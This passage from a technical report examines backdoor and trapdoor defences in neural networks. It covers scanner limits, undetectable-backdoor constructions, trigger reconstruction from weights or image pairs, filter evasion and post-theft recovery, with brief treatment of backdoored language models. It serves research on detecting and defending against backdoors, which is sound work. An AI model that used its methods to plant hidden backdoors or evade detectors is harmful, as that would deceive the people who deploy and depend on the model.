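where MAD is the median distance of all the sizes from their median. It flags a small trigger if the index is above 2. Suppose nine labels need triggers of size 80, 85, 90 and so on up to 120, and the tenth needs one of size 15. The tenth label's index is about 4.5, so the scanner flags it. If all ten labels need triggers of about size 15, none stands out.

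This is why the scanner missed the trapdoors in models that had one for every label. The limit of about 37% of labels mentioned earlier was the highest of four results. Detection became unreliable when more than 8 of 43 traffic signs (18.6%), 375 of 1,283 faces (29.2%), 3 of 10 digits (30%) or 24 of 65 faces in a smaller collection (36.9%) had trapdoors.

Beyond these limits, only the comparison between labels fails. Wang and colleagues report that the search still recovered the correct trigger for every backdoored label. When all 43 traffic signs had a backdoor, they retrained the network to ignore the recovered triggers, and the average success rate of the original triggers fell to 2.83%. An attacker who assumes that every label has a trapdoor can do the same without needing the comparison to flag any of them. On the face recognition network, which has 1,283 labels, the search took 14.6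 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics card.

Planting several trapdoors for each label, as Shan and colleagues later proposed, may not help much. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for one traffic sign. A single scan found only one, but three rounds of scanning and retraining cut the success rate of every trigger to below 5%.

These triggers were opaque patches, whereas trapdoors are faint blends. Shan and colleagues report only that the scanner raised no alarm, not whether it had recovered their triggers. Faintness could even make a single trapdoor easier to detect. An opaque 4 × 4 square has a mask of size 16, but a 6 × 6 trapdoor with a mask ratio of 0.1 has a mask of size 36 × 0.1 = 3.6, which should look even more abnormal beside the masks for ordinary labels.

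### Attacks computed on a cleaned copy

Attacks computed on a copy without the trapdoor rarely worked on the deployed network. The table shows how often the deployed network gave the label the attacker wanted, as a range across six attacks.

| Network | Attacks from the copy with the trapdoor unlearned | Attacks from the original clean network |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0% to 4.7% | 0% to 3.0% |
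| CIFAR-10 | 0% to 6.7% | 0% to 2.8% |
| YouTube Face | 0% to 4.1% | 0% to 2.1% |

Shan and colleagues suggest that learning the trapdoor changes a network so much that attacks no longer carry over.

The 3% success rate may have a simpler explanation, since targeted attacks can transfer poorly even between two ordinary networks. If attacks between ordinary networks also succeeded only 3% of the time, the trapdoor would have contributed nothing. Shan and colleagues do not report this comparison.

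A low targeted rate can also hide many other mistakes. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine possible wrong labels, so if the network picked wrong labels at random, one in nine would match the attacker's choice. A targeted rate of 6.7% could then mean that the network mislabelled about 60% of the images. The unlearning test used networks with a trapdoor for only one label, so the filter would have had no signature to check for most of those mistakes. The test counted only targeted successes, so it is unknown whether the other mistakes occurred.

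Shan and colleagues also tried pruning, which removes neurons that seem unnecessary. Accuracy fell by more than 32 percentage points, making the pruned copy a poor stand-in for the deployed network, and attacks computed on the copy succeeded less than 4.67% of the time on the deployed network. Wang and colleagues pruned more selectively, using a recovered trigger to choose which neurons to remove. In the best layer, this cut the success rates of four ordinary backdoors to below 1% and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

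Keeping the trapdoor in place did not save the defence, because Carlini's attacks avoided it without removing it.

### How well newer tools work

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against malicious backdoors and tested about 15 of the methods in more than 3,000 experiments on images. Most did much worse on harder data than on MNIST. On ImageNet, only one method, Metasift, kept the backdoors' success rate at or below 1% while preserving useful accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. The others left the backdoor working or ruined the classifier, and some did not finish within ten hours.

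Metasift screens the data before training, so an attacker who has only a finished network cannot use it. Among the methods that repair finished networks, NAD gave the best overall results on CIFAR-100, but backdoors still succeeded about 25% of the time. The adversarial-example method of Yin and colleagues worked well on CIFAR-10 but left CIFAR-100 networks with only about 3% accuracy.

The review also tested three scanners, including Neural Cleanse, on sets of ten backdoored models. The scanners found simple patch-based backdoors in several kinds of network but missed successful backdoors made with Narcissus, which keeps the correct labels on the images it alters.

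These results suggest that an attacker may struggle to remove a trapdoor from a large network, and that an owner could hide one better by planting it differently. But Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, which they say probably understated how well some methods work. They also tested only malicious backdoors. No one seems to have published a test of a recent scanner or removal method on a trapdoored network.

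### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

If one scanner misses a backdoor, another might still find it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors can escape every efficient test, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor so that a tiny change to any application gets it approved.

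Let h be the classifier that honest training would produce and h̃ the backdoored one. Whoever planted the backdoor also holds a key, which turns any input x into a nearby x′ that h̃ labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

| Pr( D(h̃) = 1 ) − Pr( D(h) = 1 ) | is negligible

which means that D reports a backdoor almost equally often for both classifiers. If D may only submit inputs and read the answers, the backdoor is black-box undetectable. If D may also read all the weights, it is white-box undetectable, which is a much stronger property.

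Their black-box construction works for any classifier. It treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible digital signature on that message. A checking circuit runs beside the classifier and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Valid signatures therefore mark malicious inputs, whereas in Garg and colleagues' scheme they mark honest ones. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier h̃ and the original h disagree, even if it can read the whole network. Somebody reading the network might still recognise the checking circuit, so the construction does not promise white-box undetectability. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

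The white-box construction is narrower. It uses a network with one hidden layer, which computes

h(x) = sign of the sum over i of wᵢ · cos( 2π( gᵢ · x + bᵢ ) )

Honest training draws the lists gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret direction. Adding the key to an input x shifts each gᵢ · x by nearly a whole number plus one half. This reverses the sign of every cosine in the model's weighted sum, which flips the label. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. But the same key works on every input, so anyone who sees an image before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

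White-box undetectable backdoors make robustness hard to certify. Suppose a training method always produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, but such a backdoor exists for it. The backdoored classifier has an adversarial example near every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one. An efficient certifier that never approves a vulnerable classifier must therefore reject nearly all the robust classifiers the method produces.

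Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it certifies a new classifier, made by averaging the delivered classifier over noise. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this averaging can also neutralise a backdoor if the noise is larger than the change the key makes. Someone who knows the noise level before planting the backdoor can design the key to make a larger change.

They also prove that an owner can rewrite any network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes its weights. The rewritten network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect. A trapdoor in such a network would survive unlearning by gradient descent. However, attackers could still train a fresh network on the network's answers, or search for adversarial examples as before, since that search changes the image, not the weights.

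Neither construction resembles Shan and colleagues' method, which plants the trapdoor by training on altered images. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through altered data would probably be detectable.

### Flagging triggers and removing backdoors unseen

An inspector who can't tell whether a network has a backdoor might still recognise the trigger when it appears in an input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. One side chooses a backdoored function from a known class, using a strategy that has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. The other side receives the function and must flag the trigger.

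If both sides have unlimited computing power, flagging the trigger is exactly as hard as learning a function in the class from examples. An inspector who can learn the function from random examples can train a fresh copy and compare its output with the original's on each new input. The trigger is rare, so the copy's training examples probably didn't include it, and the two outputs will differ when it appears.

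With limited computing power, flagging is strictly easier than learning, but it is still impossible for some classes. These classes are rich enough to allow obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. Kaneko explains that one of them is the class of all circuits of reasonable size, if a strong form of obfuscation exists. This doesn't mean that ordinary training ever produces a network obfuscated in this way.

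When the backdoor is a trapdoor, the model's owner plants it and the attacker wants to recognise it. The attacker cannot reliably do this by training a fresh copy of the model, because the copy may learn the trapdoor too. Shan and colleagues' substitute model learned it, perhaps because the attacker's queries were close to the boundaries between classes.

Someone can also remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser and colleagues, takes this approach. Kaneko describes it as the natural response when nobody can obtain representative examples of the trigger.

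An old technique called self-correction shows how someone can sometimes bypass a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Suppose a program should compute f(x) = a · x, where arithmetic wraps around at a prime p, but gives wrong answers on a secret 1% of inputs. We can find f(x) by choosing a random r, running the program on x + r and on r, and subtracting the second answer from the first. Each input is random on its own, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if x is one of the secret inputs.

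Photographs have no such exact algebra, so this example does not apply to image classifiers. Even if it did, an attacker would be cleaning only a copy of the network, and adversarial examples made on that copy would still have to work on the deployed one.

### Bait has to be findable

An owner might try to hide a trapdoor with one of these constructions. This report's own argument suggests that a trapdoor cannot be hidden in the strongest sense and still work as bait.

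Let h be the network before the owner plants anything and h̃ the network afterwards. Suppose A is any efficient search that has h̃ but no key. The signature construction guarantees that

Pr( A finds an input that h̃ and h label differently ) is negligible

By contrast, a trapdoor used as bait should lead ordinary attacks to images that h̃ labels t because of the trapdoor and that h would usually label differently. An attack is an efficient search, so if half of all attacks end at such images, an efficient search finds the backdoor with probability at least one half. That probability cannot also be negligible.

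One could object that the trapdoor might only steer attackers among existing weaknesses, by attracting attacks to images that h also mislabels. The signature construction doesn't do this either, because its checking circuit stays inactive until it receives a valid signature and so can't guide an attacker's search. Installing it would leave all the old adversarial examples in place and detect no attackers.

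The conflict is less complete for white-box undetectability. An efficient attacker cannot tell attacks on h̃ from attacks on h, but the adversarial examples found on h̃ might still carry a mark that only the owner's key reveals, much as an encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key. Such a trap would hide the mark while leaving the weakness easy to find. Nobody seems to have built one, and it would also have to ensure that attackers rarely find unmarked adversarial examples.

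Protective triggers and watermarks used to prove ownership of a model don't have this conflict, because neither needs to attract anyone. A backdoor that no search can find may therefore suit watermarking well.

### What a trapdoor can keep secret

A working trap gives attackers examples of what it catches. Shan and colleagues' filter caught at least 94% of ordinary attacks, so an attacker can label their own adversarial examples "caught" and ordinary images "not caught", and at most 6% of the first group will have the wrong label. Kaneko notes that if a share η of labels is wrong at random, the number of examples needed to learn a rule grows by a factor of about

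1 / (1 − 2η)²

For η = 0.06 this is 1.29, or 29% more examples. The calculation is only a guide, because the filter's mistakes are not random and a rule learned from the examples it caught may be wrong about images designed to escape detection. Still, estimating the trapdoor's signature in a similar way defeated the basic design.

Kaneko's experiments on language models tested how well someone who starts with only the weights can reconstruct a backdoor's secret rule. The rule was that between one and ten chosen strings must all appear in the text. A tool called Piccolo searched the backdoored model for likely triggers, and the model's own responses served as labels. For rules with one or two strings, reaching 95% accuracy took no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight strings, it took about three times as many. For ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

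More elaborate triggers therefore offer some secrecy in practice, but the owner also needs more examples to plant them. Triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words offered no such secrecy once someone trying to reconstruct them had enough labelled examples. With 10,000 triggered texts, Kaneko's reconstructions were right on 80% to 88% of test inputs, about as often as the backdoored models.

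The exact pixels of a trapdoor's trigger may stay secret, but an attacker doesn't need to know them to avoid the trapdoor's signature. If a model has a trapdoor for every label, a scanner may also fail to detect that it has any. Hiding the trapdoors' existence helps only against attackers who wouldn't otherwise think to avoid them, and an attacker loses little by taking that precaution when a model has no trapdoors.

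The owner can keep a secret more securely outside the network. Shan and colleagues' random choice of neurons isn't stored in the weights, so nobody can read it from them. The choice can change from one image to the next, and the filter can run on a server that the attacker never sees. But its secrecy depends on protecting the server, and the same protection could work for a detector without a trapdoor.

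## What a leaked or reconstructed trigger gives an attacker

An attacker who has a trapdoor's trigger can get a chosen label by adding the trigger to an image with a picture editor, without computing a new attack for each image. In the networks that Shan and colleagues built in 2020, each trigger worked on at least 97% of images. The face-recognition network had a trigger for each of its 1,283 people, so an attacker with all the triggers could make it identify almost any photograph as any of those people.

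Only the filter prevents this. While it is running, pasting in the exact trigger is a poor attack because the filter is built to detect triggered images. A leaked trigger is more useful to an attacker who also has the model's weights and can compute the signature to avoid. But Carlini's attack also worked with an estimated signature, so even this attacker gains little from the leak.

### When the filter is missing

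The filter is a separate program, so a thief who copies the network's weights does not automatically get it. The owner's staff might also export the network to a phone app without the filter, or somebody might train a new network on the old one's answers. The new network can inherit the trapdoor, as in Shan and colleagues' tests, and a product that uses it would then have the weakness without the filter.

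In all these cases the trapdoor has become an ordinary backdoor. An attacker who has the weights gains little from this, since standard attacks already work on networks with or without a trapdoor. The added danger comes from people who have the trigger but could not compute an attack themselves. Protective triggers have no filter, so an attacker can exploit a leaked one immediately.

The owner also has to guard the training data. Anyone who has an original image x, its triggered copy x′ and the mask ratio m can solve the blending formula for the trigger:

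δ = (x′ − (1 − m) · x) / m

With m = 0.1, rounding the pixels to whole brightness levels causes an error of at most 5 levels in the recovered trigger. An insider can therefore recover the trigger almost exactly from a single pair of images.

An outsider has to work from the network. Neural Cleanse can reconstruct opaque triggers, but nobody has reported how well it reconstructs faint trapdoors. The outsider may not need the original pattern, though.

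### Substitutes made without the original

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) showed in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* that a person with only a backdoored network and some test images can often make a new trigger that works as well as the original.

Their method makes the network less sensitive to small changes by placing a noise-removing network in front of it and applying randomised smoothing. Adversarial examples for this modified network need much larger changes, which show patterns that people can recognise. If the network is backdoored, these changes often include dense patches of colour related to the trigger. A person crops one of these patches or makes a plain square of the same colour. This 30 × 30 pixel square is the substitute trigger, which the attacker pastes onto other images.

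Sun and colleagues tested this with three kinds of backdoor on ImageNet classifiers that had two or five classes. The table shows how often each trigger produced the backdoor's label. MESA is an earlier automatic method for generating triggers.

| Backdoor | Classes | Original trigger | Substitute | MESA | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.6% | 98.8% | 65.3% | 20.4% |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.6% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 11.0% |
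| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.0% | 99.8% | 54.9% | 14.9% |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.6% | 82.3% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| Clean label | 2 | 90.0% | 93.8% | 35.9% | 8.2% |
| Clean label | 5 | 59.0% | 67.9% | 40.1% | 18.0% |

The substitute triggers worked more often than the originals in every case, but the test sets were small, with 50 images for two classes and 200 for five, and the table seems to list the best substitute for each network. A black-and-white trigger, chosen to blend in with pictures of pandas, left no obvious patch of colour, but Sun and colleagues still made two substitutes from it. These worked 88.6% and 83.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the original.

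A small user study is good evidence that the substitutes were related to the backdoor and were not just universal patches, which can fool clean networks too. Fifteen people with basic knowledge of machine learning examined 50 networks from TrojAI, a public collection of clean and backdoored models. The five who used the full method made triggers that worked 97% of the time on backdoored networks but only 6% on clean ones. They were also 89% accurate at telling backdoored networks from clean ones. On later TrojAI sets with more complex backdoors, the researchers' own substitutes worked 82.2% of the time on average, down from 98.8%.

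Sun and colleagues conclude that a poisoned classifier has no secret backdoor, but they tested only opaque patches and say that their method does not directly apply to blended or warped triggers. A trapdoor is a faint blend, so it is unknown whether a person could find traces of one with their method. Their evidence is experimental, and no theorem extends it to other triggers.

### Different patterns, the same activations

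A network reduces many pixel values to fewer activations, so different patterns can have the same effect inside it. Suppose the activations are a linear function of the image, φ(x) = Ax, where A turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 activations. There are then at least 2,560 independent directions n for which An = 0. If p is a trigger that the defender adds to the image,

A(x + p + n) = A(x + p)

so p + n has exactly the same effect as p although it looks different. Real networks are not linear, and pixel values have limits, but the reduction from many numbers to fewer remains.

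Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that planting a backdoor inevitably creates such alternative triggers. They say in their abstract that they prove this, but they give only definitions, an assumption and an informal explanation. They assume that most small changes to a triggered image leave its label unchanged, so adding one of these changes to the original trigger gives another trigger. But this only yields near-copies of the original, while Abad and colleagues claim that visibly different patterns must exist.

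In their experiments, they averaged the activations of triggered images, subtracted the average for clean images, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction d that describes what the backdoor does inside the network. Moving the activations of clean CIFAR-10 images along d raised the average probability of the backdoor's label from about 7% to nearly 100%. Their attack then looks for a small change to each image that maximises

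−ℓ(f(x′), t) + β · (φ(x′) · d)

The first term rewards the backdoor's label t, and the second rewards activations that point along d. With a budget of 32/255, the attack succeeded on 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images across four kinds of backdoor and two networks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it succeeded on 63% to 99%.

Abad and colleagues then applied two repair methods, NAD and BAN, to backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows how often the original trigger and the new attack still worked.

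| Backdoor | Original after NAD | New attack after NAD | Original after BAN | New attack after BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.9% | 63.4% | 11.7% | 80.9% |
| WaNet | 10.4% | 68.1% | 8.6% | 82.0% |
| Blend | 7.9% | 79.1% | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Input-Aware | 10.4% | 85.0% | 21.1% | 74.2% |

They take this as evidence that the backdoor survived the repair. But they do not report how well their attack works on a network that never had a backdoor, and targeted attacks can succeed on those networks too. Before any repair, ordinary targeted PGD, which ignores d, also reached the backdoor's label on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for three of the four backdoors, with a budget of only 8/255. Some or all of the remaining success could therefore come from ordinary adversarial examples.

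The attack is also a poor model of an outsider because it uses the original trigger to compute d and makes a new change for every image. Sun and colleagues made reusable patches without the original trigger, so their work is stronger evidence for substitute triggers.

A working filter should catch a substitute pattern that closely reproduces the trapdoor's activations, because the pattern also matches the trapdoor's signature. Carlini's attack instead moved away from those activations. Without a filter, either kind of pattern works.

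Results conflict on whether backdoors attract attacks. In one of the control experiments, Abad and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and found that the backdoor's label was among the least common results, at 1.03% for WaNet. Mu and colleagues had found that more than 40% of untargeted attacks produced that label. The difference may be due to Abad and colleagues starting from networks already trained on ImageNet, but nobody seems to have tested this. Shan and colleagues used targeted attacks in their trapdoor experiments, so their results do not settle the conflict.

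### Triggers combined with small perturbations

An attacker can also combine a backdoor with an adversarial perturbation. In one such attack, AdvTrojan, the attacker tampers with training so that the network gives a wrong output when an input has both the trigger and a suitable small perturbation. Either one alone has little effect, so a test that looks for only one of them can miss the attack.

AdvTrojan combines a trigger with an adversarial perturbation, and it needs a malicious trainer. An honest trapdoor owner would not play that role, but a leaked trapdoor trigger still gives an outsider one of the two ingredients. A weakened copy of the trigger might move an image close to the wrong label, and a perturbation could then push it over the boundary while steering the activations away from the trapdoor's signature. Shan and colleagues' experiments do not show how well their filter would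 detect this combination.

### A network that works only with the secret trigger

*Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret trigger to make stolen networks useless. Like the secret prompt for fine-tuned language models, the trigger switches on the behaviour the owner wants. It is a 3 × 3 pixel pattern, meant to come from tiny manufacturing differences in the authorised user's hardware, which a thief could not copy.

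The network is trained on images with the trigger and correct labels, and on images without the trigger and with random wrong labels. It learns to classify correctly only when the trigger is present. On CIFAR-10, one such network labelled 94.13% of images correctly with the trigger and 6.02% without it. An ordinary network of the same type labelled 94.23% correctly.

Yang and colleagues then played a thief who has the weights and knows about the lock, but not the pattern. Neural Cleanse restored an accuracy of only 31.10%. It searches for a pattern that gives every image the same label, while this trigger gives each image its own correct label. So they searched for a pattern that does that, by minimising

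average of ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ · |m|

where y is the correct label of x, x′ is the image with the candidate pattern, and |m| is the size of the pattern's mask. The reconstructed trigger restored accuracy to 91.84% according to their text, or 94.26% according to their table. Across four types of network, the attack came within four percentage points of the authorised user's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. It did worse on Tiny ImageNet, where the gap was between about 10 and 39 points.

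The thief needs some correctly labelled images to build a replacement trigger from the weights, but does not need the hardware or any example of the original trigger. Making the pattern hard to copy from the device therefore did not help.

### What the certificate covers

To stop this attack, Yang and colleagues added heavy random noise to the training images and used randomised smoothing. The standard certificate gives a radius R, and no change to an image smaller than R in Euclidean distance can alter the majority vote over its noisy copies. For an image without the trigger, the winning label is usually wrong, and it stays wrong if a reconstructed trigger changes the image by less than R.

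The real trigger must change every image it unlocks by more than R, because a smaller change could not alter the label. The certificate therefore does not protect against a thief who reconstructs the real trigger or uses another pattern at least as large. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a 3 × 3 colour patch can change an image by up to √27, or about 5.2, and a thief working on their own copy can make larger changes.

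The certificate also applies only to the vote. A thief who has the weights can run the network once per image without adding noise, or retrain it, and the theorem covers neither case. Yang and colleagues tested retraining with only 100 clean images and found almost no gain, but a thief might have more images.

They do not report any values of R or the share of images on which the reconstructed trigger is smaller than R, so the evidence for the stronger lock is experimental. The table shows accuracy for some of the networks trained with noise.

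| Network and data | Ordinary network | Locked, real trigger | Locked, no trigger | Locked, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 78.5% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 99.1% | 62.8% | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 56.3% | 18.5% | 12.2% | 12.9% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 58.5% | 15.6% | 6.1% | 10.8% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 60.9% | 32.0% | 28.1% |

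The lock stopped the earlier attack on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but the authorised user lost about 16 to 36 points of accuracy in these examples. On Tiny ImageNet the real trigger became nearly useless, and with ResNet-50 the reconstructed trigger recovered half of the small advantage the real one still gave. The obvious next test would be an attack that averages over the noise while searching for a trigger, which Yang and colleagues do not describe.

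All of this concerns who can use the network. Smoothing could also certify a radius around an authorised user's triggered image within which an attacker could not change the label. But Yang and colleagues did not measure this radius or attack such images, so their results are not evidence of a defence against adversarial examples.

### Replacing what has leaked

Shan and colleagues (2020) wrote, in a single sentence, that the owner can respond to a leak by resetting the trapdoor and the filter, but they did not test this. An overlapping team did so in *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022), which studies what an owner can do after somebody steals a model from a server. The study counts how many thefts a system can survive if the owner installs a new version after each one. A version counts as recovered if attacks computed on all the stolen versions together get the attacker's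 chosen label at most 20% of the time.

For the trapdoor defence, they gave each version different trapdoors and checked inputs for the signatures of the stolen versions' trapdoors. They compared this with their own system, Neo. The table gives the average number of thefts each defence survived, as a range over three attacks, with Neo's filter flagging 5% of harmless images.

| Task | New trapdoors each time | Neo |
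|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1 to 1.6 | 7.1 to 9.1 |
| Skin cancer | 0.9 to 1.3 | 7.5 to 9.8 |
| YouTube Face | 1.1 to 1.4 | 7.9 to 10.9 |
| ImageNet | 1.2 to 1.4 | 7.5 to 9.7 |

A reset therefore works about once. An attacker with two or more stolen versions can look for changes that fool all of them, and these changes tend to use features the versions share rather than the trapdoors, which differ between versions. The team had an interest in showing that Neo did better, but several members had also designed the trapdoor defence.

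In the 2022 tests, attacks on stolen versions carried over to the next version 86.6% of the time on average when Neo's filter was off. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 finding that at most 3% of attacks carried over from a clean network to its trapdoored version. If planting a trapdoor changed a network that much, new trapdoors should have stopped old attacks from carrying over, and the owner should have survived many thefts. The attack settings differed, but the owner should not count on a new trapdoor to make old attacks fail.

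### How Neo tells old attacks from ordinary images

Neo trains each version on the original data plus artificial images from other sources, with a different source for each label. For example, one version might learn to call stop signs "cat" and another to call them "dog". This plants a behaviour in each version, but the owner doesn't trigger it by adding a pattern to an image.

An attack computed on a stolen version usually fits that version better than the new one. For each input x, the filter takes the label y that the new version F gives and computes

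largest value over stolen versions Fⱼ of ℓ(F(x), y) − ℓ(Fⱼ(x), y)

Suppose a stolen version gives the wrong label a probability of 99.9% and the new version gives it 60%. The losses are about 0.001 and 0.511, a difference of 0.51. The difference is 0 for an ordinary image on which both versions are equally confident. After one theft, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, and at least 98.9% at 1%.

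The designers support this with a theorem about two linear models whose outputs differ by a constant D. Let e be the stolen model's error relative to the output that the attacker wants, and suppose the attack makes e² smaller than γ. The difference between the squared losses is then

(e + D)² − e² = D² + 2De > D · (D − 2√γ)

If √γ is 0.1 and D is 0.5, the difference is more than 0.15. If D is 0.2, the bound is 0 and does not guarantee a useful difference. An attacker can also weaken the bound by stopping before the attack fits the stolen model too well.

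Shan, Ding and colleagues tested attackers who did this. Such attacks were harder to detect but often failed on the new version. In one test, fewer than 36% worked on it, and 37% of those got past the filter, so at most about 13% succeeded. Attackers who built their own versions of the network did more damage. On CIFAR-10, one such attack reduced the number of thefts that Neo withstood from 7.1 to 5.4.

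The protection weakens as more versions of the model are stolen, because an attack that fits many stolen versions fits each one less closely. With seven stolen CIFAR-10 versions, the filter caught 81% of attacks. Classification time per image also rose from 5 to 35 milliseconds, because the system has to run every stolen version. An attack that succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts on average, so a model that counts as recovered may still be too weak to use in a door lock or a car.

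Neo also depends on the owner noticing each theft and replacing the model before the attacker uses the stolen copy. Shan, Ding and colleagues assume that the attacker never has the weights of the current version, has only a tenth of the training data, and wants the model to give a particular wrong label. Neo's results come from its designers' own tests, as the early trapdoor results did.

Neither a reset nor Neo repairs copies of the network outside the owner's control. If a trapdoored network was shipped to customers' devices without its filter, the leaked trigger will keep working on each device until somebody replaces the network.
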